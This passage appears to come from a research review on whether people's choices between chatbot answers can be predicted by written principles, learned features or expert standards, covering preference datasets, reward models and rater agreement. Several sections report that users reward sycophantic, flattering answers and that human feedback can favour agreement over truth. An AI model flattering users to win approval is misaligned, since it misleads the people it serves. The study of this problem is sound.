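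By majority vote, though, the first list matched 65.2% of choices and the second 60.8%, a difference of 18 pairs out of 400. Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that the second judge was making up for a weaker list.

Disagreement begins before the executor does anything. When two different models both considered one of the original principles applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time. A single model that applied the same principle twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the models interpret the principles differently. To some extent they do, but most of the disagreement would remain without any difference in interpretation between models. This is hardly better for the principles, because a rule that the same reader applies differently on two occasions leaves a good deal unsettled.

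### Rewriting the principles

Some of this trouble comes from badly written principles, which can be improved. Clifford and colleagues tested each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discarded those that rarely applied or were often wrong. If a principle was only moderately accurate, they showed a model some pairs where the principle failed and some where it succeeded, and asked for a version that corrected the failures without losing the successes. The table compares the results for five executors.

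| Executor | Original principles, new pairs | Refined principles, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle first | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A decision tree checks one principle at a time, and each result determines which principle it checks next. This makes it easy to follow but poorly suited to counting votes among principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 31 principles, that minimum is 32,768, too many for anyone to read. The poor result for single trees is therefore weak evidence about whether people follow an orderly sequence of rules.

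With refined principles, a simple majority vote across the principles did about as well as an LLM judge that could weigh them freely. The two methods agreed on 78.4% of pairs, up from 73.4% before refinement, and when they disagreed, they were right almost equally often. This counts against the suspicion that constitutions work only because a judge supplies what they leave out. At least the step from separate votes to a verdict can be made fully explicit with little or no loss of accuracy.

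The improvement came mainly from wider coverage. Averaged over the 18 combinations, a selected principle applied to about 17% of the test pairs before refinement and about 50% after it, while its accuracy rose only from about 60% to 62%. A set of thirty mediocre rules that applied to many pairs did better than a set of thirty that looked excellent but applied to few.

But the refined principles got their coverage partly by becoming more evaluative. Some have exceptions that anyone could check, such as one that favours specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Others favour details "unless they are irrelevant, incorrect, or reduce clarity". One recommends giving complete information while "avoiding both unnecessary wordiness and insufficient detail", which amounts to saying that an answer should be the right length. This principle, which a model wrote,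 falls on the evaluative side of the dilemma that Peters posed for Beardsley.

An annotator that applies such principles has to judge quality each time it votes. Clifford and colleagues instructed the annotator to be decisive and, when uncertain, to pick the answer that fits the rule better overall. If a model tends to rate one answer higher in general, it may vote for that answer under most of thirty principles that each name a good quality. The majority vote would then mostly repeat the model's overall judgement, and would agree with an LLM judge for that reason. Refinement also barely raised the rate at which different models agreed about a principle, from 72.2% to 73.0%.

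Clifford and colleagues don't report how well the same model does without principles, which is the obvious comparison. Findeis and colleagues' figure of 72.6% for GPT-4o without principles on AlpacaEval gives a rough baseline. With refined principles that GPT-4o had extracted from the same dataset, Clifford and colleagues found that it matched 68.0% of choices as a judge and 66.4% by majority vote, on 128 test pairs. The sample was small and the two studies used different pairs, so these figures don't show that the principles made GPT-4o worse, but they make it hard to claim that the principles improved its accuracy.

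The refined lists let people inspect how a decision was made. If a majority vote goes wrong, a developer can see which of the thirty votes were mistaken and argue about them one by one. As with the Hodgkin's biopsies, a formula can combine the scores, but assigning them still takes judgement.

### Features learned from the answers themselves

Movva and colleagues make the prediction without an LLM judge. They start with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each pair of answers, they subtract one embedding from the other, which leaves 1,536 numbers that represent how the answers differ but mean nothing to a human reader.

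They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild those numbers from a few others. It has 32 features, but on average only about four can be active for any one pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent a recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. This stage does not use people's choices. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request".

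Only then do the researchers bring in the choices. To estimate how much a feature matters, they fit

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

where z is how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The formula has the same shape as Bradley and Terry's, but with a sum that anyone can read in place of the gap between two hidden scores. Including length means that a feature gets no credit merely for appearing in longer answers.

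In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, though many of those refusals were correct responses to requests for toxic content. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. In Community Alignment, whose designers had a model write answers that reflect diverse values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

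These features capture people's preferences much better on Arena than on HH-RLHF. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.700 on Arena and a reward model scored 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so they achieved only 30% of the improvement. The Arena result supports generalism, because a few dozen features, several of them related to formatting and refusals, predict users' choices in conversations with no correct answer nearly as well as a reward model of this size.

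These features depend only on the two answers, not the prompt. If holists are right that a feature can help in one setting and harm in another, ignoring the prompt should make predictions noticeably worse. Movva and colleagues tested this by adding information about how prompts and answers interact to a prediction based on the full embeddings. The average score rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, though on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The small average gain doesn't refute holism, because an answer usually reveals a lot about the request, as when it begins by discussing trips to Rome for under $1,000.

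### Whether the descriptions match the features

A simple equation makes the predictions, so no judge can be correcting them. But the equation uses the strength of each feature, while people can only read the feature's description. If a description is inaccurate, the stated rule differs from the one the equation applies.

Movva and colleagues asked three outside machine learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted people's choices. By the median rating, all 47 had a clear meaning and 41 would help someone understand the data. The researchers rated only descriptions of the features, and nobody tested whether they could use them to pick out the right answers. In a similar test, a language model read each description and chose which of two answers fitted it better. The average correlation between its choices and the strength of the feature was 0.33 across all the features, including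 those the team later discarded. A person who worked only from the descriptions would therefore probably predict choices less well than the features do.

Annotators' own explanations offer some independent support. Part of the Community Alignment data includes annotators' notes on why they preferred an answer, which the researchers did not use to find the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of these notes matched at least one feature active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for random sets of four inactive features. The features therefore appear to reflect some of what annotators noticed, although many of the matches could be due to chance.

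An accurate description of recorded preferences can still suggest the wrong rule. Answers in Community Alignment that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment was a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A rule of preferring answers that don't mention sustainability would fit the recorded choices but fail on a question about solar panels. A rule of preferring relevant answers would handle that question, but applying it requires deciding what is relevant.

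Movva and colleagues also compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten from each method in five datasets. After allowing for length and for overlap within each list, 43 of the 50 features had a statistically significant relation to people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. None of them reflected the Arena users' preference for headings and bold type.

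One experiment went beyond correlation by changing the training data. The team took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a new reward model. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the original reward model scored 8.9% and the new one 46.2%. Performance on other tests, including mathematics, stayed about the same. This shows that the feature had located the examples from which the reward model was learning to reject refusals, but it doesn't prove that annotators were consciously rejecting them.

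### Building the features into the reward model

Two other teams put such features inside the reward model, so that its score is made of them from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a language model off halfway through its layers and attached a sparse autoencoder there. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w_M z_M

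Here z is the strength of a feature in the answer and w is its weight. In the larger version M is about 65,000, but only 192 features can be active for a given answer. A developer can therefore work out exactly how much each one contributed, and change a weight to make that feature count more or less towards the score. Changing the weights of some safety features shifted scores substantially on the relevant examples and hardly moved them elsewhere.

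However, a reward model's score can be split exactly into weighted features without being explained. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "calculations and programming" after looking at passages that activate it, including a chemistry answer, a remark about reusable code and the end of a mathematical argument. The label names a subject, but an answer isn't better for being about mathematics. If a user asks for a calculation, both answers will probably contain one, and the label doesn't explain why the feature should favour either of them. Zhang and colleagues report that their model does better than conventional reward models, so the features do contain useful information, but the labels convey only part of it.

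Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used far fewer features. They selected 128 that were active more often in preferred answers and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones, then trained a small neural network to combine them. With only about 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM was more accurate than every reward model they compared it with on questions about truthfulness, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. This is good evidence that language models already represent much of what such judgements depend on. But truthfulness and safety are easier to define than good writing, and SparseRM combines its features with a neural network rather than a rule that people can read.

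Using readable rules may sacrifice more accuracy on larger and more varied datasets. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) applied Movva and colleagues' method to 700,000 preference pairs, where it reached 60.4% accuracy. A different design, which reached 83.8%, divides the work among 20 scoring components, called experts, and learns which of them should handle each conversation. People can read descriptions of what the experts specialise in. One expert, for example, handles requests for advice about a personal, professional or academic problem, but it still scores the advice with a learned function rather than readable rules.

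## How far users' choices can be predicted

A rule that correctly predicts 65% of people's choices, as the better lists of extracted principles did, may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how predictable the choices are. The largest recent attempt to find out is HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific. Participants pick a topic and send each message to two anonymous chatbots. They compare the two on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and name an overall winner or declare a tie. The run through June 2026 covered 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and produced 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

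The company's researchers tried to predict these votes from the conversations. They measured features such as length, structure and hedging, had a language model score others such as sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), and fitted predictors to the results. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Further tuning changed it by no more than half a percentage point, and it was the same for raters whose votes were not used in the fitting. Predictors that used embeddings of the text were less accurate, at about 59%.

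The researchers then tried to improve the predictions. They had an LLM judge read both sides and pick the winner, and they also gave the judge the rater's own past reasoning, but accuracy changed by only about a point. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences did not help, and neither did the features drawn from a language model's explanations, which had failed the blind test.

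Prolific sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in finding that automatic predictors can't replace people. Its sales page *For gaps that automation can't fix* advertises "arbiters of taste" who can tell whether an output is good or merely liked. The result may still be right, but the company doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check whether their own predictors would do better.

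The way the study pairs chatbots also makes prediction harder. Its design paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), describes an algorithm that favours pairings whose outcome is most uncertain. This ranks models efficiently but produces many close contests, which are hard for other predictors too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings matched people's less well when the answers were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed. If Prolific had paired strong and weak chatbots at random, its predictors would probably have passed 66%.

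### What predicted the votes

The table shows three of the features Prolific tested. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that an answer's odds of winning rise by 28% when its advantage on that feature grows by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The last column converts the within-model figure into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

| Feature | Odds ratio, pooled | Odds ratio, within models | Chance of winning |
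|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures can mislead because they compare all answers regardless of which model wrote them. Suppose one model is accurate and also flatters people, and it beats a blunt, less accurate model 70% of the time purely because of its accuracy. In the pooled data, the more flattering answer wins 70% of these contests, so flattery seems to help an answer win. We can test whether it does by looking only at contests between these two models and checking whether the first wins more often when it flatters more than usual. Prolific's within-model figures approximate this comparison by adjusting for each model's overall strength.

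The adjustment lowers the odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.12, removing about 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy. For the ratio to fall, the more sycophantic models must tend to win more often. Prolific instead attributes the removed part to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but those models' losses would make sycophancy look less rewarding in the pooled data.

Adjusting for model strength may remove some of the real reward for sycophancy. If users like a model partly because it flatters them, its flattery raises its measured strength. The within-model figure is good evidence that users reward sycophancy, but it may underestimate how much.

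Achieving the user's goal had the largest effect of the three, but it is hardly a neutral description, because deciding whether an answer achieved what the user wanted is a large part of judging the answer. A language model scored this feature, and it gave 92.6% of the conversations that Petrova and colleagues analysed a 4 or a 5 out of 5. These scores may be too coarse to separate two good answers, which may be why a feature so close to "prefer the better answer" raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 56%.

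Prolific also reports that people have better taste than many researchers assume. The more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering about 2.5 times as often as a longer or more flattering answer won despite being less effective. But the company's other figures suggest that these two groups make up only about a quarter of the contests. In the rest, the differences in the measured features are mixed or very small.

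In a smaller study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. They tended to prefer chatbots that a language model had scored as more specific (odds ratio 1.33) and more sycophantic (1.18). The scales differ from Prolific's, so only the direction of the effects is comparable.

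The two studies disagree on length. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Those replies averaged only about 260 to 355 characters, a few sentences, so a longer one probably said something useful that a shorter one left out. HUMAINE's participants, however, complained of "walls of text". A rule favouring longer answers held in PRISM-X but slightly failed in HUMAINE. This could happen if people prefer answers that are neither too short nor too long.

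The reward for sycophancy appears in both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already found that human feedback can encourage answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. Sycophancy is therefore a better candidate than length for a general tendency in people's choices, though it is not a plausible standard of quality.

### What the ceiling might mean

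Three things could plausibly explain why Prolific's predictors fail on a third of the votes. The votes may be noisy, because the same person would choose differently on another day. People may have stable but different tastes, which a predictor can't use without information about each person. Or people may share a standard that nobody has managed to describe or train a predictor to apply.

Prolific argues that 66% is a natural limit. Its researchers applied factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities behind ratings that rise and fall together, to the five comparisons each participant made. A single factor explained 65% of the variance. Prolific interprets this factor as a general impression of which chatbot was better, and claims that the share of variance it explains limits how accurate a predictor can be. It thinks the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

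But the 65% measures how strongly one person's five ratings of the same conversation correlate, while the 66% measures how often a predictor can guess one of those ratings from the conversation. If people chose the overall winner by tossing a coin and then gave the same answer to the other four questions, one factor would explain all of the variance, but no predictor could be right more than half the time.

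The scales also differ, so there is no reason to expect 65% and 66% to match. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, whereas a single factor would explain about 20% of the variance in five unrelated ratings. If each side wins equally often, a predictor that is right 66% of the time has a correlation of 0.32 with the votes, so it accounts for only about 10% of their variance.

The factor analysis suggests that people's general impressions affect their ratings of specific qualities. People also find the general judgement easier to make. Petrova and colleagues report that participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Many people can evidently say which chatbot they prefer without being able to say it was better in each respect.

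### A test with repeated judgements

A better way to interpret the ceiling is to have the same person judge the same pair twice. For a given person and pair, let q be the probability of the choice they are more likely to make, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. The best possible predictor always names that choice and is right with probability q. If the person judges the pair twice, and the first judgement has no influence on the second, the probability that the two agree is

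q² + (1 − q)²

because the person must make either the likelier choice both times or the less likely choice both times.

If the best possible predictor is right 66% of the time on average, how often people agree with themselves depends on how its accuracy varies between pairs. If its accuracy is 66% on every pair, people agree with themselves 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, of the time. At the other extreme, people always make the same choice on 32% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 68%. The predictor is then right 32% + 34% = 66% of the time, and people agree with themselves equally often. Every other mixture gives a self-agreement rate between 55% and 66%.

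If people agreed with themselves more than 66% of the time, a better predictor than Prolific's would therefore be possible. The patterns Prolific's missed could be in the answers or in the person judging them. To tell which, researchers could also have two different people judge the same pair. The same arithmetic would then apply to the best predictor that has no information about who is judging.

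| One person, same pair twice | Two people, same pair | Likeliest reason for the predictor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely agree | Rarely agree | Noise |
| Often agree | Rarely agree | Personal taste |
| Often agree | Often agree | A shared standard that the predictor misses |

The test can refute a ceiling more easily than it can confirm one. If agreement is A, the best predictor's accuracy lies between A and ½(1 + √(2A − 1)). Agreement of 60% would be compatible with a ceiling of 66%, but also with one of 72%. Only agreement of about 55% would show that Prolific had nearly reached the ceiling.

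Memory complicates the test because it makes the second judgement depend on the first. Suppose people remember their first choice in 30% of cases and repeat it to be consistent, and agree with themselves 60% of the time in the other 70%. Their overall agreement will be 30% + 42% = 72%, which would wrongly suggest that the predictors were missing something. A long delay reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which also lowers agreement.

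People may remember less about their choices than one would expect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. But other people who didn't report the swap gave explanations that fitted their original choice, so a first judgement can leave traces that people aren't aware of. Wu also cites experiments in which swapping the face people had chosen for one they had rejected influenced their later choices, so a first judgement may even create the preference that a second one seems to confirm.

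Prolific plans a study in which the same people make the same comparisons twice, but it has not yet run it. HUMAINE also can't show how often two people agree, because each participant judges their own conversation.

### How often people agree

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

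If the true rate of agreement is 68%, the best predictor for those pairs would be right between 68% and 80% of the time, which is above Prolific's ceiling of 66%. However, with only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. The result gives some reason to doubt that 66% is a general limit, but it can't show that Prolific's own votes are more predictable than that.

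In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues measured consistency another way, by having people rate the four chatbots out of 100 and rank them in the same sitting. The highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, and, excluding ties, the ratings and rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. People often contradicted themselves even though they had just read the conversations and could remember their ratings, so these figures are an optimistic estimate of how stable their preferences were.

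Some judgements may be unstable because there is no preference behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in the original PRISM data where the same person had scored identical exchanges differently. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed 25 of the 44 inconsistencies they examined to content that gave people no plausible basis for a preference. In 14 others, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, people could reasonably have had different considerations in mind each time. Because the team selected cases for their inconsistency, these counts don't show how common the problem is.

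Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain such reversals. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the answers in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. People can evidently judge similarity fairly consistently, although a one-point change could reverse a close preference.

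How often people agree with each other varies with the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs of answers was close to 80%, with ties allowed. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs, or 77% without ties.

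Other datasets contain more disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where they had only slight preferences. Wu's participants matched the recorded choices in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, and the researchers who built that dataset had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

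Researchers often treat such figures as an upper limit on prediction. The study of research reports explicitly uses 71.4% as the limit, and the researchers conclude that their predictor, which was right 65.68% of the time, had closed most of the gap. But a predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if its judgements are less noisy than theirs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives an example from labelling conversations. If human raters are right 84% of the time, two of them will agree 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the time. A language model that is right 93% of the time will agree with a human rater about 79% of the time.

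By the same reasoning, the best possible predictor for the research reports should be right at least 71.4% of the time, and could be right up to 83% of the time. The existing predictor therefore falls short by at least six percentage points, and possibly by as many as 17. This is evidence that, at least for research reports, experts share a standard that the predictor has only partly learned.

### Models of individual users

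HUMAINE's participants have personal habits of judgement. In about 42% of votes, people rated the winner higher in nearly every specific respect, and in about 41% they rated it higher in only some and tied the rest. In the other 17%, they chose a chatbot that they had rated worse in at least one respect. Someone who had judged in a particular way once was on average 2.7 times as likely to do so again as would be expected by chance. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of these differences in style.

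A rater's history also helped predict whether they would declare a tie, but not which chatbot they would choose. Prolific infers that people largely agree about what is better and differ in how they decide. This is weak evidence against a role for personal taste, because the study has little data on each person. Only 2,386 of the 23,707 participants made five or more comparisons, and five votes are far too few to learn how much someone values warmth, detail, brevity and caution.

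Other public datasets have the same problem. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,383 users. The researchers kept only users with at least five preference pairs and removed requests where personal taste was unlikely to matter or where several LLM judges agreed. This left 131 users.

Kirk and colleagues had more information about each person, and used it to train models instead of predictors. They trained one model on everyone's PRISM choices and another that also learned from each person's own choices. On a 100-point scale, people rated the shared model 4.3 points higher than the original model, and the personal one 5.8 points higher than the original. About three quarters of the personal model's improvement therefore came from preferences people shared. The researchers caution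 that even the shared model may give somewhat personal answers to people who ask about different subjects.

The same study shows that it is hard to imitate a particular person. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values, and ranked the chatbots after reading that person's conversations. It put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the person did, while the person's own ratings matched that order for about 78%. The general information in a profile captured only a small part of what made someone's judgements consistent.

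More specific information can improve predictions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a weighted sum of about a dozen readable features to predict choices in 291 pairs where the participant had called one answer much better. Some features concerned the answer's form, such as its length and number of headings, and three concerned personal information, including whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The sum predicted 72.8% of choices correctly for people whose data had not been used to fit it, and 67.0% without the three personal features.

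An LLM judge given the written criteria but no fitted weights was right only 59.6% of the time. On a few hundred pairs of one unusual kind, a human-readable formula therefore did much better than a judge that weighed the criteria itself. Because the formula used the same weights for everyone, the result also suggests that a general rule can take account of personal circumstances without a separate rule for each person. The formula still relied on a language model to decide which assumptions were unwarranted.

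General-purpose judges are less accurate than they could be when researchers deliberately test for personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no leading model exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject area. Such a benchmark shows that personal preferences can matter, but it doesn't measure how often they determine an ordinary choice between two chatbots.

Differences in people's values may decide few choices partly because chatbots' answers tend to express similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers that the researchers had written or edited to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when the researchers asked 21 language models the same questions in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values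 and self-expression. Someone grieving might want a chatbot to speak of their faith, but choosing between two answers that offer only secular comfort will not reveal that preference.

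## Expert judgement of fiction, prose and research

Editors can often tell that a paragraph is wrong before they can explain why. Their skill is partly tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put all of it into words. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1982 finding by the psychologist Teresa Amabile that expert readers agree closely when they rank stories and poems. If experts share a standard, it is puzzling that they struggle to write it down.

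People may be able to pass the standard on only through examples, much as Hume's true judges acquired their taste by practice and comparison, or the standard may consist of criteria that experts have stated badly. Researchers can test this by having the same judge compare the same pairs with written criteria, with examples of experts' verdicts, and with neither. If criteria help as much as examples do, experts can state their standard. If only examples help, the standard may be tacit or the criteria may have been poor, so the test is better at refuting the claim that expertise is tacit than at confirming it.

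### Stories that Reddit readers preferred

Fein and colleagues took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They kept only stories with at least ten votes and pairs whose vote totals differed by at least a quarter. The winner also had to be the story posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. Longer stories won about 65% of these pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

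Of ten LLM judges not trained on the examples, the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, which agreed with the readers 73% of the time. The best reward models trained on the examples agreed 78% of the time. One of these was a Llama model with 8 billion weights. An untrained Llama model of that size agreed only 58% of the time, so the examples helped a small model a great deal. But Claude, a large model, achieved about four fifths of the trained models' improvement over guessing without the examples, so it had already learned much of what Reddit readers like.

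Choosing examples carefully mattered more than having many of them, because examples can teach the wrong rule as easily as a badly written list of criteria can. When the researchers trained a smaller model on over a million pairs without balancing the lengths, its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it usually preferred the longer story.

Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for the untrained judges. Some listed criteria such as imagery, tension and insight, one simply asked the judge to compare the quality of the stories, and others asked which story would get more votes. They used whichever prompt worked best for each family of models but didn't report how each prompt scored, so readers can't tell whether the criteria helped.

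One pair illustrates why such criteria are hard to write. The prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, God and Satan fight for years until Satan wins and smears God's blood over the walls of a room in an asylum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and noticed that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Both of these stories have a twist, so a rule favouring twists can't decide between them. A rule favouring humour picks the winner, but seems a poor guide to another prompt in the collection, "Make me cry in two sentences."

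The team also used Movva and colleagues' method to learn 32 features, which predicted 61.2% of the readers' choices. This improvement over guessing is only 40% as large as the trained reward models'. The descriptions of two of the most heavily weighted features are also hard to tell apart. Detailed internal thoughts and self-reflection by the protagonist counted in a story's favour, while first-person narration that stays with the narrator's own perspective counted against it. Anyone working from these descriptions would struggle to judge a story whose narrator reflects on their own feelings.

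### Whether writing out reasons helps

If experts' standards consisted of criteria, a judge might do better by working through its reasons before giving a verdict. Fein and colleagues trained some reward models to do this, using explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These models were 72% or 74% accurate (the paper gives both figures), while similar models that only named the better story reached 78%. The researchers think that explicit reasoning adds noise when a model judges a story. But GPT-4.1 itself agreed with readers only 70% of the time as a judge, so the trained models may have been less accurate because they learned its poor reasons.

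Reasons did help in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). Two professional writers explained a few judgements, citing phrases from the paragraphs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then imitated their explanations for the rest of the training data. A large Llama model trained to choose between paragraphs scored 57.6% without explanations in its training data and 70.2% with them. More than half of that gain came from the smallest of the five test datasets, which had only 144 pairs, so the gain may not be typical.

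The explanations that helped were about particular phrases in particular paragraphs, which is what Isenberg thought critics' reasons were about. A model could learn from them where to look without learning a general criterion. The experiment is therefore evidence that words can help convey a standard of prose, but it doesn't show that the words have to state rules.

### Edits as examples

A judge can use sensible criteria and still reach a strange verdict. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a language model that compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version. The model preferred its own, citing conciseness, emotional depth, imagery and flow. Most editors would accept those criteria, but many would disagree with how the model applied them.

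To teach models a better standard, the researchers used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by writers trained in creative writing. The writers had made about eight edits to each paragraph, cutting clichés, ornamental prose and needless explanation. The researchers assumed that the edited version was better, so each edit session produced a preference pair without anyone having to explain why. The writers had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers made four training examples from each of 1,000 paragraphs, for a total of 4,000. Two examples showed the pair in opposite orders, and the other two showed each version separately with its score.

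They tested the resulting reward models on 4,729 judgements from five datasets. Four datasets contained judgements by experts, and the fifth, from Chatbot Arena, contained judgements by members of the public. The table gives the accuracy of the best trained model and several others. The last row shows the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes and tested on the same datasets.

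| Judge | AI text or human text | AI drafts and edited versions | Two human writers | Long stories | Public's choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on edits | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 80.6% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 85.4% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 40.3% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 56.2% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
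| Trained on Reddit votes | 50.2% | 47.8% | 66.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 53.1% |

The model trained on edits has the best average, but it beats o3 in only two columns. One of these compares AI text with human text, and experts nearly always preferred the human text. Pangram, which only detects AI writing, got every pair in that column right. A model could do equally well there with the rule "prefer the text that a person wrote", which relies only on a neutral description. The rule can't help choose between two human writers, and Pangram did no better than chance on such pairs.

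The other column contains AI drafts paired with writers' edited versions. The model scored 72.6% on these pairs, compared with 56.5% for Pangram, so it had learned more from the examples than how to detect AI writing. GPT-4o and o3 tended to choose the version the experts had rejected. The test pairs came from the same collection of edits as the training data, so the result shows that the model had learned this group of writers' standard, but not necessarily a more general one.

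The comparison of two human writers is the most useful for our question, because a judge can't succeed by spotting AI text. One passage in each pair was by an award-winning author and the other was a student's imitation of that author's style. Five examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these 300 pairs from 47.7% to 67.3%, and more examples didn't raise it further. But o3 reached the same level without any examples, as did a model trained on the votes of Reddit readers, so the examples may have led GPT-4o to apply a standard it had already learned rather than teaching it a new one. Some of the published passages may also have been in the models' original training data.

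As a separate check, Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, then revise each draft 20 times. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision that the reward model scored highest. The writers agreed with the reward model about 66% of the time overall. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The reward model had therefore learned something about how much better one version was, which a list of criteria often doesn't specify.

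Reddit readers are a poor substitute for such experts. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes depend partly on a story's humour, when it appeared and the author's reputation. Their reward model did no better than chance at predicting experts' choices between AI drafts and edited versions. It also transferred poorly to new stories. The team had OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked members of the public to compare the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. People preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time.

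### Proposals for research

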